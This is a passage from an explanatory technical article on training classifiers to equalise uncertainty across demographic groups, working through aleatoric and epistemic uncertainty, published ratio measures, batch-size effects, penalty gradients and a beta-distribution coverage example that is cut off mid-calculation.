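# Training a model to be equally uncertain about every group: what the penalty changes and what it leaves alone

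## Why can a model be less sure about one group than another?

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones into categories. Suppose a bank trains one to predict the probability that a loan applicant will repay, using records of 500 past borrowers from one demographic group and 20 from another. If 80% of the recorded borrowers in each group repaid, the bank can estimate the larger group's repayment rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, but the smaller group's only to within about 18 (using the usual 95% margin of error). The bank knows less about the smaller group, and ideally the model's uncertainty would reflect that.

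Some researchers consider a difference in uncertainty between groups a kind of unfairness in itself. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, call a model fair when its uncertainty is the same across groups. A developer can also train the model until the difference disappears. The effect of that training depends on what caused the difference and on what the uncertainty figure measures.

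A model learns by adjusting its internal parameters to lower a training loss, a score for how badly its outputs fit the recorded outcomes. The standard loss for probabilities is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The loss is 0.105 for an outcome given a probability of 0.9 and 2.303 for one given 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Suppose 70% of a group of applicants really do repay. The model's average loss on them is 0.611 if it outputs 0.7, 0.693 if it outputs 0.5, and 0.765 if it outputs 0.9. The true probability gives the lowest average loss, but that loss is still above zero. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, write the expected loss as the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the outcome, which is 0.611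 here and which training can't change, and the second is a divergence that measures how far the model's output is from the truth, which training can reduce.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) defines a model as calibrated if each score equals the share of positive outcomes among all cases with similar scores, so that about seventy of every hundred applicants scored 0.7 repay. Calibration doesn't require the model to be sure of anything. If 80% of a group repay, a model that outputs 0.8 for every member is perfectly calibrated for that group but can't tell one applicant from another. So a model can be well calibrated for both groups and still give mostly sharp probabilities (0.97, 0.05) in one and mostly vague ones in the other.

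### Noise and lack of knowledge

A model's probabilities can be vague for two reasons, and deep learning's names for them owe much to *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, meaning that outcomes or labels vary even among cases with the same recorded features. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and, as Kendall and Gal put it, "can be explained away given enough data". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may put it at 20% but have little confidence in the estimate because she has little data.

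In the bank's case, the noise is the same for both groups. A yes/no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which here is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The lack of knowledge differs, because the standard error of the estimated rate is five times as large for the group with 20 records. Another 480 loans to that group would remove this difference, but the variance would still be 0.16.

Neither kind is a fixed property of the people concerned, though. Noise depends on which features the bank wrote down. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of the outcome Y among cases with recorded features x, and give the example of a die. With nothing recorded, the roll is pure chance; with every relevant physical quantity measured, there is no chance left in it. They also derive what an omitted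 feature adds. Take applicants who look identical on file and of whom 70% repay, and suppose that half of them have steady jobs and repay 90% of the time, while the other half have irregular work and repay 50% of the time. On the file as it stands, the noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Once the bank records the type of job, the average falls to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The missing 0.04 is the squared distance between 0.7 and the two true rates, which the shorter file had counted as chance. (For the irregular workers the true figure, 0.25, is higher than 0.21, so the shorter file understated theirs. Gruber and colleagues show that this can happen in general.)

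Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that extra features tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data to fit. If a bank splits 20 borrowers by type of job, it may be estimating each rate from ten people. With 500 borrowers, the same split will hardly raise its epistemic uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty depends on the class of models considered as well as the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw a small set of points that straight lines can separate, with a new case to classify. Every straight line that fits the points puts the new case in the same category. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some boundaries that fit the same points put it in one category and some in the other. An analyst can therefore reduce epistemic uncertainty by assuming more, but the resulting certainty is worth very little if the assumption is false.

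### Four causes of a gap

The most obvious cause is having few records for a group. If the training data includes only 20 borrowers from a group, a slightly different 20 would have produced a noticeably different model. Chen and colleagues split each group's prediction error into noise, bias and variance, and they count this effect as variance, which is how much the predictions would change from one training sample to another. Lending also tends to prolong the shortage, since a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) treats this selective feedback as a separate source of uncertainty, and adds that uncertainty may be higher for groups that past decisions excluded.

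Still, a group's size explains less than one might expect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment that removed more and more of a disadvantaged group's records from the training data. Equal opportunity, which compares how often the model identifies the actual positives in each group, hardly changed in any of the datasets. This measure covers only decisions, and a model can make the same decisions from less certain probabilities, so the result doesn't show that removing the records was harmless. But it is evidence against assuming that the smaller group must get worse results. In Chen and colleagues' study of deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of the five groups, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 70.8%.

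Collecting more records doesn't fix wrong labels if the new records have the same fault. If 90% of a group repay but one label in five is wrong at random, the recorded repayment rate is 74%, and the apparent noise rises from 0.09 to 0.19. One-sided errors can instead lower the apparent noise. Suppose 20% of a group default and half of those defaults are never recorded. The recorded default rate is then 10%, the apparent noise falls from 0.16 to 0.09, and the model looks surer about the group with worse records. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked for this kind of problem in American mortgage lending. They suspected that disadvantaged borrowers more often use lenders, such as payday lenders, that don't report defaults to the main credit bureaus. Adding payday-loan data to their models did not narrow the difference between groups, so this fault seems not to be the main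 one in that market.

Blattner and Nelson found that credit files tended to contain less information about minority consumers. They linked credit reports for 50 million consumers to property and demographic data, and measured how well a widely used credit score predicted later default. They used the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. It was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in what the files contained (how sparse they were, whether they showed past defaults, how many kinds of loan they covered) accounted for 46% to 53% of the AUC gap between groups.

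Blattner and Nelson also tested whether the gap came from having too few minority applicants in the data. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities, then tried a separate model for each group and re-weighted the data so that the groups counted equally. Neither change made any real difference to the gap. The data included plenty of minority applicants but too little information about many of them. That missing information acts as noise relative to the recorded features, and adding more applicants with equally thin files would not reduce it.

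A technical choice that looks neutral can also remove features. D-Vlog, a dataset of video blogs for detecting depression that Kuzucu and colleagues use, cuts every video off at 596 seconds. If one group tends to record longer videos, it loses more of its material. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that in linear regression, even measurement error of the same size for everyone can harm predictions for some groups more than others. Noise in a feature flattens the fitted line, which pulls predictions towards the population average. Predictions suffer most for a group whose own average is far from that.

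The remaining cause is a model that fits one group badly. If repayment rises steadily with income in one group but rises and then levels off in the other, a straight line may fit the first group well and the second badly. The second group then gets systematic errors (bias, in Chen and colleagues' split), and more data of the same kind won't remove them. A more flexible model might, but it would also need more data, and the group with 20 borrowers already has too little.

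### Splitting the uncertainty of a yes/no prediction

To attach numbers to the two kinds of uncertainty, practitioners often train an ensemble: several models for the same task, whose disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For a yes/no outcome the arithmetic is short. Write p for one model's predicted probability and p̄ for the average over the models. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − p̄)²

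The left side is the total uncertainty, the variance of a yes/no outcome with probability p̄. The first term on the right is the noise that the models estimate, on average, and the second is the variance between them. To check the identity, note that the first term equals p̄ minus the average of p², and the second equals the average of p² minus p̄². The averages of p² cancel and leave p̄ − p̄². Here are three models that give one applicant probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9:

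| | p | p(1 − p) | (p − p̄)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.183 | 0.027 |

The aleatoric part is 0.183 and the epistemic part is 0.027, which add up to 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3. If all three models had output 0.7, the total would still have been 0.21, but all of it would have been aleatoric. The total depends only on the average prediction, so someone who sees only that average cannot tell whether the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or from differences between the models' predictions. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) extends the split to outcomes with more than two categories by summing it over the categories, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the same equations. The value of each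 part for a group is its average over the group's members.

### Underlying and reported uncertainty

Every entry in that table comes from a trained model and is calculated without checking it against the world. The reported uncertainty, which is the number a trained model gives, may therefore differ from the underlying uncertainty. The underlying uncertainty is how unpredictable the outcome is from the recorded features, together with how much doubt the available data leave about which model is right.

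Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial problem, where they knew the truth, to show that an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be much too low. Part of their curve wiggles sharply and has almost no noise. An ensemble of ten neural networks smoothed over the wiggles, and its noise estimate included the resulting error. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there stayed low because the networks all made similar errors. The researchers then drew twenty new datasets, trained ten networks on each, and found that these predictions varied more than the ordinary ensemble's. The ordinary ensemble's members had all learned from one dataset and differed only in things like their random starting points, so their disagreement didn't reflect how much the predictions would change with different data. For the bank, this means that ten networks trained on the same 20 borrowers may agree quite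 well even if 20 borrowers were too few.

The two reported parts of a model's uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic, may not be separate measurements. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites an ensemble trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) think the problem starts with the vocabulary, because the two words are used for more than two distinct quantities.

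A gap between groups can therefore be a gap in underlying uncertainty or in reported uncertainty. The bank can narrow the underlying gap by making more loans to the smaller group and recording how they turn out. The reported gap should then narrow too, provided that the model tracks the data. But the reported gap will also narrow if something pushes the ten networks' outputs for the smaller group closer together, even though the bank still has the same 20 records.

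## How is an uncertainty gap measured and turned into a training loss?

Training lowers a number, so a developer who wants to close the gap must first write it as one. Kuzucu and colleagues offer a simple way. They average a model's reported uncertainty over the members of each group, then divide the minority group's average by the majority group's. They do this separately for the epistemic part, the aleatoric part and the total. A ratio of 1 meets their definition of fairness exactly, and they accept anything between 0.8 and 1.2, a tolerance that they take from earlier research on disparate impact. (The verdict can depend on which group goes on top. A ratio of 0.81 passes, but the same gap written the other way up is 1.23, which fails.)

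To get several predictions for each person, they mostly use a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They draw the weights ten times to get ten slightly different predictions, then split the uncertainty into noise and disagreement as one would for an ensemble. Some of their aleatoric averages are close to 0.5, although p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, so they evidently add the variance of "yes" to the variance of "no". This doubles every figure but doesn't change the ratios between them.

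These are the main ratios from their tables:

| Data | Groups compared | Records | Epistemic ratio | Aleatoric ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic set 1 | minority / majority | equal | 1.01 | 4.68 |
| Synthetic set 2 | minority / majority | equal | 2.75 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic set 3 | minority / majority | equal | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| COMPAS | Black / white | 3,175 / 2,103 | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| COMPAS | women / men | 1,175 / 4,997 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
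| COMPAS | under 25 / over 45 | 1,347 / 1,293 | 4.35 | 3.36 |
| Adult | Black / white | 2,817 / 25,933 | 151 | 1.00 |
| Adult | women / men | 9,872 / 20,380 | 521 | 1.00 |
| D-Vlog, audio only | women / men | 639 / 322 | 1.38 | 1.32 |

### What the ratios pick up

Kuzucu and colleagues built the synthetic sets to show that their measure and the usual fairness measures can disagree. On synthetic set 1 the model is 95% accurate for both groups and makes mistakes at similar rates, but its average aleatoric uncertainty is 0.4926 for one group and 0.1053 for the other. On synthetic set 2 the accuracies are again equal and the epistemic averages are 0.0011 and 0.0004. (In the text of the paper they give this ratio as 275. The table has 2.75, which agrees with the averages.)

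Synthetic set 3 is the reverse case. The uncertainties are almost equal, but the model is 74% accurate for one group and 93% for the other, with false positive rates of 38% and 4%. The result was similar on real data from D-Vlog. With sound and video combined, both uncertainty ratios were 1.00, but accuracy was 59% for women and 73% for men. A developer who gets the ratio to 1 could therefore still have a model that is wrong far more often about one group.

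The total can also hide a gap in one of its parts. On synthetic set 2, the epistemic ratio is 2.75, but epistemic uncertainty makes up less than 1% of the total, so the ratio of the totals is 0.88, well inside the tolerance. Equalising the total would in practice mean equalising the aleatoric part.

COMPAS is a set of 6,172 criminal defendants' records that researchers use to predict who will reoffend. It has about 1,000 more records for Black defendants than for white defendants, yet the model's epistemic uncertainty was 1.55 times as high for Black defendants. It also has four times as many records for men as for women, and the model's uncertainty was twice as high for men. So the measure depends on more than the number of records. Kuzucu and colleagues see this as a strength, and suggest that the higher values reflect faults in the data, such as biased labels, that the number of records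 would not reveal.

There is a duller possibility, which comes from the arithmetic of probabilities. A network of this kind first computes a score z and then turns it into a probability p with an S-shaped curve, whose slope is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.09 at 0.9. If the score varies a little from one draw of the weights to the next, the variance of the resulting probability is roughly

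variance of p ≈ [p(1 − p)]² × variance of z

A group whose predictions lie nearer to 0.5 will therefore show more epistemic uncertainty even if its scores are no less stable. On COMPAS, the aleatoric ratio of 1.46 would by itself produce an epistemic ratio of about 1.46², or 2.1, which is more than the 1.55 the researchers found. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every member of a group has the same prediction, but it means that the figure for Black defendants need not show that the model has learned less about them.

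The Adult figures deserve much less weight. Adult is a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the ratio of 151 comes from dividing about 0.0001 by 0.0000006. Both numbers are negligible on a scale that runs to 0.5. The text describes the gap between the sexes as being against men, but women have the higher uncertainty in the table. The table also gives total uncertainties (0.0003 to 0.0008) that are smaller than their aleatoric part (0.01), which is impossible if the total is the sum of the two parts.

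Kuzucu and colleagues argue that their measures are harder to manipulate than measures of the predictions alone, because they draw on many predictions for each person and the underlying uncertainty is "largely immutable for a given model and a dataset". They also note that the measures are differentiable and could serve as a loss function, but warn that forcing the values together "will not necessarily change the 'real uncertainties'".

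The two remarks are consistent only if one distinguishes underlying uncertainty from reported uncertainty. The ratio is fixed once a model has finished training. During training the model is still changing, and taking ten predictions instead of one gives no protection, because training can adjust all ten. In one of their tests, changing the number of neurons changed the uncertainties but not the order of the groups. They did not train a model on the ratio, so their results show how the measure behaves when nobody is optimising it.

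### Writing the penalty

Let A be the group with the higher average uncertainty and B the other one. Write Ū for a group's average reported uncertainty. The loss is then

L = task loss + λ(Ū_A − Ū_B)²

The task loss is usually log loss, and the penalty weight λ sets how much the gap counts relative to it. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

Penalties on other kinds of gap have the same form. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the absolute difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities, without first rounding the probabilities to yes or no. Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation* that rounded decisions give training no direction. A rounded decision stays the same when the model's parameters change slightly, so its gradient is zero almost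 everywhere. (The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and training moves the parameters the opposite way.) Uncertainty measures avoid this problem because they are smooth functions of the probabilities.

A published loss is close to the formula above, but it compares categories rather than demographic groups. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior*, worked with evidential models, single networks that output both a prediction and an amount of "evidence" for it. They found that the models produced more evidence for categories with many training examples. To reduce this gap, they added λ times the variance of the categories' average evidence to the loss, and raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. With two categories, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between their averages,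 so this is the same penalty up to a constant factor.

Adding the penalty to a version of the researchers' method seems to have helped, raising accuracy on a set of object photographs from 79.1% to 84.3%. But the categories were the model's possible answers. Giving a rare category more evidence makes the model choose it more often, and the researchers tested on data in which every category was equally common. A demographic group is not a possible answer, so there is no reason to expect the same gain from equalising evidence between groups.

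Choosing λ is hard because the gaps in the two kinds of uncertainty differ so much in size. On COMPAS, the averages for Black and white defendants differ by 0.0721 for aleatoric uncertainty and by about 0.0002 for epistemic uncertainty. The squares of these gaps are 0.0052 and 0.00000004. With λ = 10, the aleatoric penalty would add 0.05 to the loss, enough to affect training. The epistemic penalty would need a λ of more than a million to add as much.

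A ratio avoids this because it doesn't depend on the scale. *RESFL* (2025), for example, normalises its gap in epistemic uncertainty for that reason. But a ratio is unstable when the lower average is close to zero. For the Adult ratio of 151, a penalty of (ratio − 1)² would be 22,500, far more than a log loss that is usually below 1. The squared logarithm of the ratio is smaller (about 25 in this case), and it treats 0.8 and 1.25 as gaps of equal size, which Kuzucu and colleagues' tolerance doesn't. All these formulas can reach zero either because the more certain group becomes less certain or because the less certain group becomes more certain.

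### Small groups in small batches

Neural networks usually train on a small random batch of records at a time, so the penalty's group averages are computed over each batch. This works poorly for the bank's 520 borrowers, because a batch of 32 contains on average only 1.2 borrowers from the group of 20. More than a quarter of the batches contain none, which leaves the gap undefined, and more than a third contain exactly one, so the group's average is based on a single person.

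Squaring a noisy gap also changes what the penalty measures. Suppose n_A and n_B members of the groups are in the batch, and that uncertainty varies within the groups with variances s_A² and s_B². Then, on average,

squared gap in the batch = true squared gap + s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B

If the true gap is 0.02, its square is 0.0004. If uncertainty varies within each group with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the batch has one borrower from the smaller group and 31 from the larger, the other two terms add up to 0.0026, more than six times the squared gap. Most of the penalty then comes from variation within groups, so training would push borrowers in the same group towards equal uncertainty, whether or not the groups differed.

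Researchers who penalise gaps in predictions have met the same difficulty and found partial remedies, the most direct of which is a bigger batch. *fairret* (2023) reports that the average penalty over batches of about 1,024 closely matched its value on all 39,133 test cases, whereas on very small batches it was "mostly meaningless". Its experiments use batches of 4,096 to be safe. *MIFair* (2026) likewise requires batches large enough to represent every subgroup. A bank with only 520 records in total can't fill a batch of 1,024, but it could put all its records in one batch.

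Another remedy is to choose batches that always contain both groups. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) balances the groups within each batch, which reduced unfairness on the Adult and COMPAS test data for several methods. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) keeps drawing records until a batch has at least two from each group, and proves that this biases the ordinary prediction loss because such batches no longer reflect the whole dataset. Incremona and colleagues mention a third option, a moving average that combines the estimates from successive batches.

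Small batches may do less harm than expected from the arithmetic, because errors in opposite directions can cancel over many steps. *FairGrad* (2022) also relies on estimates from single batches and calls the small-batch ones unreliable, but on a large set of celebrity photographs it produced a fair model at every batch size tried. For the bank, however, the steadier average would still come from the same 20 people, and a balanced batch of 32 would contain 16 of them every time.

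### What the gradients contain

Suppose the bank trains an ensemble of M models with a penalty on the epistemic gap. Write D for the gap, Ū_A − Ū_B, and p_m for the probability that model m gives to one applicant in the less certain group A. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty about that applicant is the average of (p_m − p̄)². Its rate of change with p_m is 2(p_m − p̄)/M. (Moving p_m also moves the average p̄, but the deviations from an average sum to zero, so that effect cancels.) The applicant counts for 1/n_A of the group's average, and the rate of change of λD² with D is 2λD. Multiplying the three gives

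gradient of the epistemic penalty = 4λD(p_m − p̄) / (M n_A)

In group A, a model whose probability is above the ensemble's average gets a positive gradient, so training lowers that probability, and it raises the probability of a model below the average. In group B, n_B replaces n_A and the sign is reversed, so training moves the models' probabilities apart.

The three models in the earlier table gave an applicant 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the penalty moves each prediction a quarter of the way to the average, they become 0.55, 0.7 and 0.85. The epistemic part falls from 0.027 to 0.015. The average prediction stays at 0.7, so the total stays at 0.21 and the aleatoric part must rise from 0.183 to 0.195. Some of the uncertainty that counted as lack of knowledge now counts as noise. In a real network, training changes the probabilities only through the scores. The curve that converts scores to probabilities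 is flatter near 0 and 1, so the average would also drift slightly.

For a penalty on the aleatoric gap, the relevant quantity is the average of p_m(1 − p_m), whose rate of change with p_m is (1 − 2p_m)/M. The same steps give

gradient of the aleatoric penalty = 2λD(1 − 2p_m) / (M n_A)

This is negative when p_m is above 0.5 and positive when it is below. In the less certain group, training therefore pushes a probability of 0.7 up towards 1 and one of 0.3 down towards 0. In the more certain group, it pushes every probability towards 0.5. If two applicants from group A had very similar files and predictions of 0.55 and 0.45, training would push the first prediction towards certain repayment and the second towards certain default.

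Neither formula contains a label, meaning the recorded outcome. If the bank swapped every "repaid" and "defaulted" in its records, the penalty's gradient would be identical for the same model outputs. The bank could also compute the penalty on new applicants whose outcomes are still unknown. The formulas don't contain the number of records behind a prediction either, only the number of group members in the batch. The model learns about repayment only from the log loss, whose gradient with respect to the model's score is p − y, where y is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted.

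The labels still limit how far the aleatoric penalty can shift predictions. If 70% of a set of applicants repay, raising their predicted probability from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the reported noise from 0.21 to 0.16 but raises the average log loss from 0.611 to 0.639. The labels constrain the epistemic penalty less, because the models' predictions can move closer together or further apart without changing their average.

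*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) reports models moving apart in this way. Ensemble members normally train separately, but Jeffares and colleagues trained them together to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction. That loss equals the members' average loss minus a term for their disagreement, which for squared error is the variance between them. More disagreement therefore lowers the loss, as it does for group B under the epistemic penalty.

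The members disagreed in an easy way, with some shifting their predictions up and others shifting theirs down by a matching amount, so that the shifts cancelled in the average. This disagreement did not carry over usefully to new data. On ImageNet, five networks of a standard design (ResNet-18) reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained together. The experiment had no demographic groups and no uncertainty-gap penalty, so the size of the accuracy loss may not transfer. The same mechanism applies to an uncertainty-gap penalty, which also ties the members' training together because its gradient for each member depends on the average of them all.

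### Closing the gap by scaling the evidence

In an evidential model the adjustment takes one step. For a yes/no outcome, the network outputs two non-negative amounts of evidence, one for each answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues describe the standard recipe, which adds 1 to each amount and treats the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of the probability itself. Call the results a and b, with the starting 1 included, and let S = a + b. The model's prediction is p = a/S, and its epistemic uncertainty is the variance of that distribution:

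variance = p(1 − p) / (S + 1)

Suppose the model gives evidence (8, 2) for a typical applicant from the smaller group and (32, 8) for one from the larger.

| Evidence | Prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 0.8 | 0.16/11 = 0.0145 |
| (32, 8) | 0.8 | 0.16/41 = 0.0039 |

The predictions are the same, but the variances differ by a factor of 3.7. If training multiplies the smaller group's evidence by four, (8, 2) becomes (32, 8) and the gap disappears. Every prediction is still 0.8, so accuracy, calibration and every decision are unchanged. The total uncertainty also stays at 0.16, but a larger share of it now counts as noise, as in the ensemble.

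Evidence can naturally be read as a count of past cases. A statistician who starts from (1, 1) and sees seven borrowers repay and one default arrives at (8, 2). She would need to see 31 repayments and seven defaults to arrive at (32, 8). Multiplying by four therefore adds the equivalent of 30 borrowers whom nobody has observed. Even if the evidence had tracked the number of records perfectly before the penalty was applied, it would not do so afterwards.

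Ordinary log loss depends only on the prediction, so it does not change when the penalty raises the evidence from (8, 2) to (32, 8). The task loss that Chen, Xu and colleagues use also depends on the amount of evidence, because it averages log loss over the whole distribution. If 80% of the applicants really repay, raising the evidence lowers this task loss from 0.555 to 0.513, so the change reduces both the task loss and the penalty. The penalty can also close the gap by cutting (32, 8) to (8, 2), but that increases this task loss.

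Training can scale one group's evidence alone only if the network's inputs distinguish that group from the others. The inputs don't need to include a field for group membership if other features, such as a postcode, predict it well enough.

### Training that uses uncertainty without equalising it

Several methods with similar names use uncertainty in fair training without trying to equalize it across groups, so their results are not evidence about the penalty. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation* (Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each training example's loss by (1 + σ)^κ, where σ is the model's epistemic uncertainty about the example and κ sets the strength, so uncertain examples count for more. The labels stay in the gradient because the weight multiplies the ordinary loss. The method needs no information about groups.

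Stone and colleagues tested the weighted loss on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Almost all the pictures were grey in five of the categories and in colour in the other five, so a model could use colour as a shortcut. Pictures with unusual colouring for their category made up 5% of the data but 20% of the tenth with the highest uncertainty. The weighted loss cut a measure of bias from 0.074 to 0.035 and raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.2%. Part of the drop in bias came from switching to a Bayesian network, which lowered the measure to 0.060 without any weighting. Most methods that used information about which pictures had unusual colouring did better. Stone and colleagues add that the method may fail if the training data contains too many examples from the disadvantaged group, because uncertainty may then no longer identify the examples that need more weight.

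Tahir, Cheng and Liu (2023), in *Fairness through Aleatoric Uncertainty*, use noise to decide where to pursue accuracy and where to pursue fairness. They reason that extra training can't improve accuracy much on very noisy cases, so pursuing equal treatment there sacrifices the least accuracy. However, their printed formula does the opposite of what they describe, giving noisy cases more weight in the accuracy term. Their fairness term is the difference between the groups' average log losses. It depends on the labels and falls to zero when the model predicts equally well for both groups, however certain the model is. On photographs of celebrities, the method had better balanced accuracy than two rival methods (0.602 against 0.562 and 0.549) and the smallest gap between groups in how often it found the true positives. It did worse than both on a broader measure that also counts false positives.

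Incremona and colleagues penalise mutual information, a measure of how much a model's decisions reveal about a person's sex or age. They compute it ten times for each batch, each time with a random fifth of the network switched off, and average the results so that the penalty doesn't rest on one overconfident set of predictions. They state that they add no term for the variance between the runs. Like an uncertainty-gap penalty, theirs doesn't use the true labels, and they had to limit its weight. Their loss is (1 − α) times the prediction error plus α times the penalty. They kept α at 0.8 or below because with α closer to 1, the classifier often gave almost the same output whatever the true label was.

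## What can such a penalty change, and what is out of its reach?

A penalty works by changing a model's parameters, so it can affect only what depends on them. It can make the model's errors smaller or larger, but it can't change the randomness in repayment or the number of borrowers on record.

### Noise

Suppose that a share q of the applicants with a given file repay, and that the model gives all of them the probability p. Its expected log loss is

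−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Adding and subtracting q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) splits this into two parts:

expected log loss = [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] + [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

These are the entropy and the divergence that Jiménez and colleagues describe. The entropy contains q but not p, so it is "the same whatever the model", as *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) puts it. The divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

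Suppose two groups are the same size, and all the applicants within each group have identical files. In group A 70% repay, and in group B 90% do. With enough data, ordinary training gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, and the reported variances of 0.21 and 0.09 are correct. To close the gap in variance completely, the model must give both groups the same probability (or two that sum to 1, such as 0.3 and 0.7, which would fit far worse here). The shared probability with the lowest log loss is the average repayment rate, 0.8.

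| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reported variance, no penalty | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Reported variance, gap closed | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Log loss, no penalty | 0.611 | 0.325 | 0.468 |
| Log loss, gap closed | 0.639 | 0.362 | 0.500 |
| Wrong yes/no predictions, either way | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The average log loss rises by about 0.032 nats (units of log loss with natural logarithms), and all of that rise is divergence. The model still predicts repayment for everyone, because 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are all above one half, so it is still wrong for 30% of group A and 10% of group B. Repayment is as unpredictable as before in both groups, but the model is now overconfident about group A and underconfident about group B.

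A routine calibration check would miss the change, because 80% of all applicants scored 0.8 repay. Checking the groups separately would show repayment rates of 70% and 90%. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the expected loss more finely, into miscalibration, grouping loss and the entropy given the features. Grouping loss arises when a model gives the same score to cases with different true rates. Here the miscalibration is zero, so the check finds nothing, and the grouping loss accounts for the whole 0.032.

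The average reported variance rises from 0.15 to 0.16 because the scores now contain less information, which is also why it was higher when the bank's file left out the type of job. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibrating a model's scores after training can repair only the miscalibration. Adjusting a score of 0.8 can't recover a distinction that the score no longer contains. The bank could recalibrate each group separately, but that would bring back the scores of 0.7 and 0.9, along with the gap.

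In practice a squared penalty stops somewhat short of this, because its gradient shrinks along with the gap while the log loss keeps pulling the predictions back towards the true rates. With λ = 10 in this example, the predictions settle at about 0.78 and 0.82. The variances then differ by 0.02 instead of 0.12, and log loss has risen by 0.022. A larger λ would bring the predictions closer together and raise log loss further, but it would not change how noisy the outcomes are.

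### Too few records

For the effect of scarce data, suppose that the true repayment rate is 0.6 in both groups, and that the bank has 500 records from one and 20 from the other. Before seeing any records, it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After k repayments among n borrowers, its belief about the rate is a beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet distribution that evidential models use, with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its mean and variance are

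mean = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

variance = mean × (1 − mean)/(n + 3)

If 300 of the 500 repay, the 95% interval for the repayment rate runs from about 0.56 to 0.64, but if 12 of the 20 repay, the interval is wider, from 0.38 to 0.78. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows the same effect in the Adult census data. With a uniform prior, the interval for a fairness measure ran from −0.19 to 0.49 for one small subgroup and from −0.13 to −0.10 for a large one.

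A penalty on the epistemic gap rewards the model for making these spreads equal. As in the evidential example, the model can multiply both of the small group's parameters by the same factor, until they add up to 502 instead of 22. This keeps the mean the same but cuts the variance by a factor of 503/23, or about 22, and makes the interval about 4.7 times narrower.

Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the truth, so a 95% interval should have a coverage of about 95%. The coverage of the rescaled intervals is the total probability of the repayment counts whose intervals contain the true rate, 0.6. For 13 repayments, for example, the mean is 14/22 = 0.636, the standard deviation is √(0.636 × 0.364/503) = 0.0214, and the interval is 0.636 ± 1.96 × 0.0214, or 0.594 to 0.678. This interval contains 0.6, so the coverage includes the probability of exactly 13 repayments, which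 is 77,520 × 0.6¹³ × 0.4⁷ = 0.166, where 77,520 is the number of ways to choose 13 borrowers out of 20.

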